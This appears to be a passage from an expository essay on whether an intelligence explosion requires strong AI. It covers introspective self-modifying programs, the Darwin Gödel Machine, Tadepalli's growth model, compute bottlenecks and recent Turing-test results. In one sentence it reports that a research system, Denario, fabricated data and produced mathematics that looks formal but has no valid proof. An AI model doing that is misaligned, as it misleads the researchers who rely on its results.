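The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shared Lucas and Penrose's doubt that a computer could match the brain. If they were right, a machine would fall short in ability as well as in understanding. Lucas relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He believed that people can see the truth of statements that a given machine cannot prove. From 1965 onwards, Dreyfus argued that human expertise is mostly intuitive know-how that depends on context and nobody can write down as rules.

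Chalmers answers Dreyfus the same way he answers Lucas and Penrose, by allowing for other kinds of machine. Dreyfus denied that the brain manipulates symbols by explicit rules but accepted that it might work like a neural network. The leading AI systems today are neural networks that learned their skills from examples. Dreyfus's criticism applies best to early AI programs with hand-written rules, such as Schank's story programs.

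The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence because no machine in the class he labels M2 can create one in the class M3. M2 contains ordinary computers, which can compute whatever a Turing machine can, while M3 contains hypothetical machines that can compute more. He also placed humans in M3 and concluded that AI can never reach human level either.

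Chalmers has four answers:

- Intelligence varies enormously within a class. If humans are in M2, so are mice and apes, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top.
- The theorem about creation covers only what a computer can do with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. An M2 machine that could handle physical materials might assemble an M3 device from them.
- There is little reason to think that humans are in M3.
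- If they are, natural processes in the brain must put them there, and engineers might use the same processes.

The first answer is enough by itself, because a claim about the ultimate limits of computation does not show how far the best human researcher is from those limits.

### What consciousness would change

Consciousness affects how good an intelligence explosion would be, even if it doesn't affect whether one happens. Two futures could have the same cures and the same machines, except that the machines are conscious in only one. Both futures may be good if people are still around to benefit, but in the one with conscious machines, people would also have to ask whether the machines suffer and whether switching one off harms it.

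If machines replaced people, consciousness could matter more than anything else. Some people hope to survive by uploading, or transferring their brain's processes to a computer. If Searle is right that an emulated brain would not be conscious, a world inhabited only by uploads might still produce excellent science and music, but no one would enjoy them.

Chalmers expects uploads to be conscious, partly because of a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If chips could not support consciousness, the person's consciousness would have to fade away while they sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers finds this very strange but not logically impossible, so he describes his reasons as inconclusive, like everyone's reasons for thinking that other people are conscious.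 A civilization might therefore go through an intelligence explosion without knowing whether any of the successors it built were conscious.

### Building what nobody fully understands

Self-knowledge is a different requirement from consciousness. A thermostat with a fault light has a little self-knowledge and presumably no consciousness. A machine that must improve itself would seem to need a lot of self-knowledge, since a mechanic who doesn't know how an engine works is unlikely to improve it.

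According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander holds that designing a system with greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. People are nowhere near having either. Chalmers replies that they may not need them. Engineers could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory later, once they had a copy to experiment on. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, in which case knowledge of the human mind would be of limited use.

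Events since have supported Chalmers. Engineers trained today's language models by adjusting billions of numbers until the models predicted text well, without a complete theory of how the finished models would work. Researchers are still trying to find out. Human intelligence came from natural selection, a process that involves no understanding. Building something intelligent therefore does not require complete self-knowledge, but some weaker form might still be needed for the improvements to continue.

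Von Neumann raised that possibility with his idea of a critical size, below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. Animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and over time evolution has produced more complex ones. Von Neumann wanted to know how this was possible, since a builder must contain both a plan of its product and the machinery for carrying out the plan, and so would seem able to build only things simpler than itself.

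He imagined an automaton floating in a container full of spare parts. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain, it has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever a blueprint describes
- a copier, B, which duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order
- a blueprint of A, B and C together

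The controller first has the copier make two copies of the blueprint. The constructor uses up one to build a new A, B and C, and the controller attaches the other to the finished machine. The machine thus uses the blueprint in two ways, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. The blueprint therefore need not contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain a smaller picture, and so on for ever. Living cells turned out to do something similar with DNA.

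The machine can also have a further component, D, that does some other job and is described in the blueprint. If an accident alters the description of D, the offspring will have a different D and will pass it on. Most such changes will be useless, but a few will help, and the machines that have them will leave more descendants. Damage to the description of A, B or C usually produces a machine that cannot reproduce. Each machine needs a complete description of itself, but the line can become more complex in this way without any machine understanding that description or anything else.

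Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely or calculated the critical size. He described complexity as "the potentiality to do things", which is close to ability.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose introspection as the AI counterpart of von Neumann's threshold. Self-reproduction cannot be the threshold in AI, since any computer can copy a file. By introspection they mean a program's ability to simulate its own operation and use the results to decide what to change. They emphasize that this is a computational capacity, not conscious experience.

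In each cycle of their model, a program reads its own source code, x, and simulates running x for at most T steps. An evaluator, V, judges the simulated run. A modifier, M, then writes new source code, which becomes the next program in the series.

It may seem impossible for a program to contain and examine the whole of itself. A theorem from the 1930s by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that it is possible. Take any computable procedure f that turns one program into another. Kleene proved that some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does:

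φₑ ≃ φ₍f(e)₎

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that the two sides give the same outputs for the same inputs. In effect, e can obtain its own source code and apply f to it. The simplest example is a quine, a short program that prints its own text. Like von Neumann's automaton, it uses a template as both data and instructions. If f is the cycle of simulating, judging and modifying, the theorem guarantees that a self-modifying introspective program exists.

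Zhang and colleagues then prove a result in each direction. The first is that a program with this structure can, in principle, eventually turn itself into any other program. In their proof, the evaluator approves everything, and the program stores every possible text one at a time, in order of length, until it reaches the target and installs it. This has little to do with improvement. To reach a particular text of only 125 characters, at eight bits each, the program could need about 10³⁰¹ steps, and most of the texts on the way would be gibberish.

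The second result is that the structure is necessary. Consider a finite program that can write any content into any part of itself, keeps this ability afterwards, and meets two conditions:

- Nothing outside the program supplies it with its own code.
- The program computes each change itself, instead of changing at random or at someone else's hands.

Such a program must contain a complete description of itself and the means to decode it. The proof uses the case of an edit that changes nothing, which requires the program to output its entire source code. The program cannot store a literal copy of that code, because no finite text can contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part. It must therefore store a description and expand it, as von Neumann's automaton does.

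The proof is sound for programs of that kind, but an AI system that improves AI doesn't have to be one. It needs to make some useful changes, not every conceivable change. It can also look up its own code. For example, a programming agent at an AI company could open the files where its developers keep that code. Then the first condition fails, and the proof that the system needs a description inside itself no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues accept this but say that such improvement is not autonomous. For the singularity, however, it makes no difference whether the description is inside the program or in a separate file.

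A program can also have a complete description of itself without understanding it. A quine, for example, has all of its own source code but cannot improve any of it. The theorem shows that a fully self-modifying program has access to itself, but Aleksander was asking for insight.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it begins with this introspective structure. Even if they are right, the structure would not guarantee that each change was an improvement. They do not know whether the threshold is sharp or whether self-improvement gets gradually easier as self-knowledge increases.

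### Why self-correction levels off

Zhang and colleagues support their conjecture with evidence that language models have only partial knowledge of themselves and soon stop improving on their own, a condition they call "quasi-introspection". Larger models are better at predicting which questions they will answer correctly. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests some private access to itself. Song and colleagues (2025) compared what 21 models reported about language with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. They found no sign of private access, since a model's reports matched the probabilities of similar models as well as its own.

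The same review describes several attempts at self-correction. In Self-Refine (2023), a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own answer, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that without outside feedback, models could not reliably correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that when models trained to reason at length reflect on a mistake, they can reinforce it.

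Weak self-knowledge could explain these results, but so could a lack of information. A student who marks her own exam without an answer key will miss most of her mistakes, because whatever misled her the first time will probably mislead her again. Knowing herself better might tell her which topics to double-check, but not the answers. The experiments with outside feedback also suggest a lack of information, since models improve much more when they are told whether they were right. The earlier studies tested models that are now far behind the best, so they are weak evidence for a permanent limit.

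Introspection would not remove every obstacle either. When models train on text that earlier models wrote, their outputs become less varied with each generation, an effect known as model collapse. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, because the fault is in the training data.

### Proof or trial

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which exists mainly on paper, requires extensive knowledge of itself. It runs one program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial software, its environment and the rewards it can earn. It may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now would earn more reward than continuing to search for a better one. If the axioms are consistent and the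 reward is well defined, every rewrite it makes is the best available by that standard.

Schmidhuber thought this put AI well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers was more cautious because attempts to build Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. One difficulty is that nobody can write down axioms that capture a messy environment, and a proof is only as reliable as the axioms it starts from. Another is that the machine may be unable to prove in a reasonable time that a useful change is an improvement.

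Every self-improving program faces a further difficulty. Rice's theorem, a standard result about computation, implies that no procedure can always determine from an arbitrary program's code whether its behaviour meets a given standard. Zhang and colleagues use it to prove that no evaluator can always tell whether a proposed change is an improvement. So even a machine with perfect access to its own code could not predict the consequences of every change. It would have to test many changes by running the new version.

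The Darwin Gödel Machine, which a different group of researchers introduced in 2025, evaluates each new version by running it. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the scaffolding around it. The agent looks at records of tasks it has failed, proposes a change to its scaffolding and rewrites the code. The researchers' software then tests the modified agent on programming problems and, if it still works, adds it to an archive. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, including mediocre ones, because these sometimes lead to good ones.

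Its developers reported that the share of problems it solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from about 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The system had only partial self-knowledge, since it could read its scaffolding but not the workings of the language model inside, which stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues stress that it also depended on outside benchmarks and criteria written by people, which they say makes it a weaker example of autonomous self-improvement.

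That dependence does not count against it as a step towards a singularity, since evolution also depended on an outside test, survival. But testing must be fast enough to keep the loop going, and self-knowledge affects the speed. Suppose a test takes an hour. If one change in a thousand helps, a system that makes changes at random will need about six weeks of testing for each improvement. If the system understands itself well enough that one change in ten helps, it will need ten hours. Running many tests at once shortens the wait but uses more chips. A system can therefore make up for some lack of self-knowledge with more computing power or time.

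Testing also depends on having a good test. Chip speed and training cost are easy to measure, and a system cannot go far wrong by improving them if the test also checks for things like heat. Comparing how good two systems are at research is harder, because the results of good research may take months to appear. A benchmark also stops being useful once systems solve nearly everything in it, so someone has to keep writing harder ones, and at present people do much of that work. A machine that took it over would need to know what good research looks like, which is knowledge about the world more than about itself.

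## Whether AI must match people at every task

AI research includes writing better benchmarks, reading the literature, thinking of ideas, writing code, getting time on the chips, working out why experiments failed and deciding what to try next. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 categories of task. Strong AI, in the ability sense, could do all of these jobs and nearly everything else people do with their minds. Whether an intelligence explosion requires strong AI depends on what happens to research when AI can do some of these jobs but not others.

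### The slowest link

One argument that AI would need broad abilities is that research jobs depend on each other. Programs that write flawless code are of little use to a team that doesn't know what to build. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here, because if AI did nine jobs out of ten instantly, the tenth would still take people as long as ever. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries with stagnant productivity take up a growing share of costs as other industries improve. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, so concerts have become expensive compared with clocks. In research, the tasks that only people can do would take up a growing share of the time, until they limited the speed of the whole process.

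Many existing research systems still rely on people for some steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews systems that automate parts of research, and in most of them a person chooses the question or the dataset. In the Virtual Lab, a biology project from 2025, AI agents designed candidate molecules in simulated meetings, but people set the agenda, repaired the scripts and did the laboratory work. Another system, Denario, works across several disciplines but leaves people to judge whether a result is new. It has also fabricated data and produced mathematics that looks formal but has no valid proof. People have kept these tasks so far, but AI may eventually do them. A system called the AI Scientist already covers the process from proposing an idea to reviewing the finished paper.

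Adding more copies of a system might not make up for an ability it lacks. In the simplest growth models, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. The economist Karthik Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

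### Specialists working together

Even if research needs many abilities, one machine need not have them all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited job such as translating a text or designing a part. One of the services is developing new ones, so if a customer wants something the collection cannot yet do, the collection builds a system that can. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he said that the comprehensiveness of the services takes the place of the generality in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

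In Drexler's model, the collection of AI services improves as a whole. One tool searches for better network designs, another adjusts training settings and another prepares data, as such tools already did in 2019. Together they build better AI systems, including better versions of themselves. No program has to rewrite its own code, because, in Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". A translation program, for example, doesn't need the ability to build translation programs. A separate development service can learn from the experience of every copy in use, and can use far more computing power on one upgrade than any copy uses on a translation. Drexler thought a general agent that transformed itself would be harder to build, so the services would be a more direct path to an intelligence explosion.

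At the time, he didn't think specialised tools could do everything. He expected that "for some time to come" people would have to supply the fundamental innovations and define what the tools should search for. But faster testing would let people get more out of each idea, including the many small ones that help only in combination.

Drexler's argument shows that no single program has to match people at every task, but the collection of programs might still have to. If the collection could eventually provide any intellectual service that people can, it would be strong AI in the ability sense. Kurzweil defines strong AI by its abilities and doesn't specify how many programs may share them.

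The computer scientist Nick Szabo goes further and doubts that "general" intelligence is a coherent target. He argues that human minds are not general, because many machines and animals can do things that people cannot. Engineers have been automating intelligence piece by piece for centuries, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece had its own period of rapid growth, but intelligence as a whole did not. Modern economies are highly specialised, so even if someone built a general intelligence, specialised machines would outcompete it. Szabo also argues that machine learning works well only where people can simulate the world accurately, as they can with electrical circuits, and concludes that no runaway is coming.

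Szabo's doubts about generality don't support that conclusion. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, so is the ability to do AI research, and engineers could automate it piece by piece without a general machine. Szabo accepts that computers have helped to improve computers since the first compiler. His point about simulation is a stronger objection, because some parts of research may lack a test that is both accurate and easy to run.

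AI has since turned out to be less specialised than either Szabo or Drexler expected. One language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that specialisation in today's teams of AI agents is often superficial. The "specialists" may all be the same general model with different instructions, and the team gains mostly from working in parallel. People gain much more from dividing up their work. In the report's example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. A general model has less need to specialise because it can switch trades when it gets new instructions, whereas a person takes years to learn a second trade.

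Breadth is therefore a less distant goal than it seemed when Szabo was writing. But a model that can attempt nearly every task may still fail at some important ones, and how much AI can speed up research depends on how many of those remain.

### How fast a partly automated laboratory can go

Tadepalli's October 2026 model treats AI research as a long list of tasks. AI can do a share α (alpha) of them, which he calls its capability, and only people can do the rest. Its efficiency is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can do. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed, and managers assign both wherever they help most. Chips in the model only run AI researchers.

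The result depends on how far more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, more of one task can't replace any of another, just as extra wheels don't make up for a car's missing engine. At higher values, a laboratory short of people with good judgement about which experiment to run can partly compensate by running more experiments. If σ is 1 or more, the human tasks no longer impose any fixed limit on research.

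Suppose σ is below 1 and AI becomes so efficient that effective compute is unlimited. The automated tasks then take no time, and only the human tasks hold research back. Compared with the same people working without AI, research can go at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast. Imagine a hundred researchers, spread evenly over ten equally demanding tasks. If AI takes over nine of the tasks, all hundred people can work on the tenth, which then gets ten times as much attention as before. If the tasks cannot substitute for each other, research as a whole becomes ten times as fast. If they can substitute to some extent, research speeds up by more than that, because the laboratory can also do vastly more of the nine automated tasks.

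| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | 1,070 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times | 1.1 million times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from the research group Epoch AI's model of the whole economy. Other economists have used 0.5 and 0.67 in similar models. Nobody has measured the figure for AI research, and the table shows that the speed-up depends heavily on it. With 90% of tasks automated, the speed-up could be at most tenfold if tasks cannot substitute for each other, but up to 370-fold if the figure is 0.61.

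Unlimited effective compute is an idealisation, so the next table shows results for limited amounts. It keeps σ at 0.61 and measures effective compute as the equivalent number of AI researchers per human researcher.

| AI researchers per human researcher | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 times as fast | 11 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 5.5 times | 68 times | 101 times |
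| 1,000 | 5.8 times | 207 times | 959 times |
| unlimited | 5.9 times | 367 times | 134,000 times |

Research becomes hundreds of times as fast only when AI can do most of the tasks and there are a great many AI researchers to do them. If AI can do only half the tasks, going from ten AI researchers per person to a thousand barely helps, because people still have to do the other half. With ten AI researchers per person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't help at all, because the same ten are spread over more work.

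### Why both have to keep growing

A laboratory that could automate only 90% of its research tasks could still have a very large burst of progress. But the burst would not sustain itself, because new ideas keep getting harder to find while research speed is capped.

Tadepalli works out what an explosion needs by starting from Jones's equation, with research speed R in place of the number of researchers:

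dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, A is the level of AI technology, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects how quickly good ideas run out. He then adds two assumptions about what better technology does:

- The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ), so a larger μ (mu) means that AI takes over tasks faster.
- The work a chip gets done on the automated tasks grows as A^η, so a larger η (eta) means that AI gets cheaper to run faster.

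In the long run, R cannot grow faster than the supply of AI researchers, which rises as A^η. It also cannot grow faster than the ceiling set by the human tasks, which rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). The slower of these two sets the pace. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × R^λ / A^β, which keeps rising only if R^λ outgrows A^β. An explosion therefore needs both

λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1.

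Tadepalli calls the quantities on the left-hand side the efficiency returns and the capability returns. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar λ > β.

With the earlier values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and with σ = 0.61, each doubling of A has to make AI at least 54% more efficient and automate at least 15.5% of the tasks that still need people. If tasks cannot substitute for each other, each doubling has to automate at least 35% of those tasks.

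In this model, the human share never reaches zero, but an explosion can happen anyway. The defenders of breadth are right that no sizeable group of research tasks can stay out of AI's reach for good. If AI never learned to do a particular 5% of the work, that 5% would eventually stop the acceleration. But AI doesn't need to match people at every task before the acceleration starts. The model also includes only AI research tasks, so a machine's inability to write a good novel or comfort a patient has no effect on the acceleration.

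### An even chance in the simulations

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, just above the threshold. Put another way, each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and it takes a factor of 2 to keep the loop going. The figure comes from dividing the growth of efficiency, a factor of about 2.5 a year, by the growth of staff at the leading laboratories, about 2.4 a year. (He divides the logarithms of these factors.)

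The efficiency figure is an average of four measurements that differ widely. Three imply that the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2 a year. The fourth counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones, and gives a factor of 2.6 for the whole period from 2012 to 2023. Without the fourth, the efficiency returns would be about 1.2. The prices customers pay for a given benchmark score have fallen much faster, by a factor of about 13 a year according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware, competition between companies and the money spent on training, so they overstate how much the software has improved.

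The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, well above 1, but it takes more steps to derive. Because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, Tadepalli uses time horizons from the evaluator METR, which track the length of the tasks that AI can complete. He combines them with the time that skilled people needed for 96 of METR's tasks and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He counts only the 46% of the growth in time horizons that he attributes to better software, since an explosion with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on larger training runs.

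The weakest step is the assumption that AI takes over tasks in order of length. A senior researcher may need only five minutes to choose between three research directions, but that choice could be one of the last things AI does well. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much of research lacks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5, so there is little data on long tasks. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks cannot substitute for each other would cut them by nearly the same amount, and making both changes would cut them to about 0.5.

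To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing his six inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough. The opposite happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. The ranges that contain 95% of the results are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

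The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so, as he stresses, it is not the probability of an explosion. It does show that the published data are compatible with either outcome. He has more confidence in another result, that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. That should surprise anyone who expects missing abilities to hold up an explosion. In this model, the likelier obstacle is that AI researchers will not become efficient fast enough. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

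The model has several limitations that could change the answer. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such superhuman judgement to drive the explosion. It assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation. It also ignores the computing power needed to run experiments. Its data come from different periods, with staff growth measured from late 2022 and the main efficiency figure from April 2024 to November 2025.

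### Waiting for experiments

Ideas for training AI better have to be tested, and testing them takes chips. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results. An AI that matched people at every task would face the same limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and try to measure how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, researchers can get around a shortage of chips by designing better experiments, and the loop may accelerate. If it is below 1, the shortage limits research however many researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely,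 because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

However, the limit could be high. Suppose thinking and computing matter equally at the start and the number of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing is 0, additional thinkers add nothing. At 0.5, an unlimited number of them would at most double the research effort, but at 0.89 they could multiply it by roughly 300.

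Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher, which suggests that computing is a good substitute for researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of computing goes with about 28% more computing per researcher.

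The rival estimate accounts for the growth of experiments along with the models. A test that was close to full scale in 2018 would be tiny by 2024 standards. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, instead of its raw computing power. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

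Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Without direct figures for research computing, the estimates assume that it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This weakens the second estimate most, because it means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so the data can reveal little about the effect of changing it.

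The first estimate, 2.58, is also less solid than it looks. Whitfill and Wu report that their results held up when they changed the method, but the estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the cost of computing differently. That is below the threshold of 1 that matters for their argument, although not by enough to be sure that the true value is below 1. Including the size of the largest models also changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count.

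The estimates differ because of disagreement over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. A one-time gain of that kind would make research faster, but its pace would not keep increasing. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, which is a much narrower ability than strong AI.

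Experiments also affect Tadepalli's result, though his model leaves them out. If research effort includes the computing power spent on experiments, it has grown faster than the number of staff. By his figures, the efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to about 0.8, and the loop slows down.

### Infinity on a narrow scale

All these models track a quantity A that might rise sharply, but a rise in A need not raise everything people mean by intelligence. Ord shows that a narrow measure of ability can even go to infinity while the system still lacks abilities that people have.

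His simplest example is the average time between a system's mistakes. Like the second of Hutter's two chess scales, it rises sharply as the system nears perfection, and it becomes infinite when the system makes no mistakes. Even then, the system has only scored 100% on its test and may be unable to do anything else.

Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained one infinity at the centre and another at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came from the coordinates he had used. Ord suggests that some apparent singularities in AI progress could also come from the choice of coordinates.

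METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between mistakes. If it became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work METR tests, however long the task. AI might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, continuing to learn on the job, or being creative. Ord thinks gains on measures like this are unlikely to drive an explosion, because they measure how long AI can keep working, and an explosion requires rounds of improvement to become shorter.

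Effective compute is a more serious case because the growth models rely on it. With unlimited compute, an AI system could solve a great many problems but might not do well in every field. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Where nobody can reliably score an answer, performance might level off however much compute is available.

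Tadepalli's equations have the same feature. If both returns are above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date, and until then there are still research tasks that only people can do.

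## Open-ended dialogue as a condition

As long as people do some of the research, they and the AI systems have to exchange ideas and results, and the easiest way to do that is to talk. Some people go further and consider conversation the most important ability. They have in mind a machine that can converse on any subject as a person does, for as long as the other speaker likes. Besides answering questions, it has to remember what both sides have said, notice misunderstandings and follow unforeseeable changes of subject.

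### Turing's game and Turing's pile

The idea of testing machines by conversation goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which begins with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which while the man misleads them. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers now treat as standard, a judge chats by text with one person and one machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably identify the person.

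Turing liked typed questions because they can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so a machine cannot prepare by mastering one of them. His sample questions move from poetry to arithmetic to chess. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness replies that it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by 100, whereas an instant, correct answer might have revealed a machine.

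Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that people often confuse this forecast with the test itself.

Later in the paper, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, a type of nuclear reactor, in answer to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He suggested that an idea given to such a machine might be like a neutron entering a pile that is too small, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a big enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were "supercritical", so that a single idea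 may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

If each idea prompts k others on average, the threshold is k = 1. Below it, one idea from outside leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) ideas in total, counting the original. That is 2 ideas if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A mind just below the threshold can therefore be very productive, but it needs a steady supply of ideas from elsewhere.

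Turing did not claim that the comparison proved anything, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". The comparison also concerns only the supply of ideas. A supercritical mind could produce endless ideas of the same quality without becoming more intelligent. For an intelligence explosion, some of the ideas would have to improve the mind that has them, or help to build a better one.

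### Two dates, sixteen years apart

A reader commenting on Szabo's essay against the singularity made the clearest claim that conversation is the condition, defining the singularity as the time "when computers first pass the Turing test". Szabo replied that this was one definition among many and that there are countless possible Turing tests, some of them easy. He added that talking passably like a human is nowhere near thinking like one. The reader specified the version of the test used in a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

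Kurzweil had bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out strict rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges also have to rank it as at least as human as two of the three people.

Although he made the bet, Kurzweil does not equate passing the test with the singularity. In *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Galeon and Reedy (2017) quote him predicting that AI will pass "a valid Turing test" in 2029 and that the singularity will happen in 2045. On his book's website, Kurzweil describes machines that match human intelligence as "just the precursor". According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' summary of the book's argument, he rules out the early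 2030s because human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough.

In Kurzweil's account, computing power starts growing long before 2029, and passing the test does nothing to speed it up. This weakens the reply, which a defender of the reader's definition could make, that the test triggers the singularity after a sixteen-year delay. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, machine intelligence would grow about 65,000-fold between 2029 and 2045. His singularity arrives when that growth is large enough, and he is flexible about how large. In 2017 he spoke of multiplying human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while the publisher's summary of his 2024 sequel keeps the date but reduces the figure to a millionfold.

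### Machines that pass

Kurzweil's bet is still open, but machines have passed shorter tests. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants from Prolific, an online research platform. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

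Some of the AI systems had only basic instructions to convince the judge that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also had the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI system over the real person.

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
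| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a control. A machine passes if judges do no better than chance at telling it from a person, but that could also happen if the judges paid no attention. The judges usually spotted ELIZA, so they were capable of telling a person from a poor imitation. A few took ELIZA for the human because they thought no modern AI would be so rude.

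The typical five-minute game had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages but still could not reliably identify the person.

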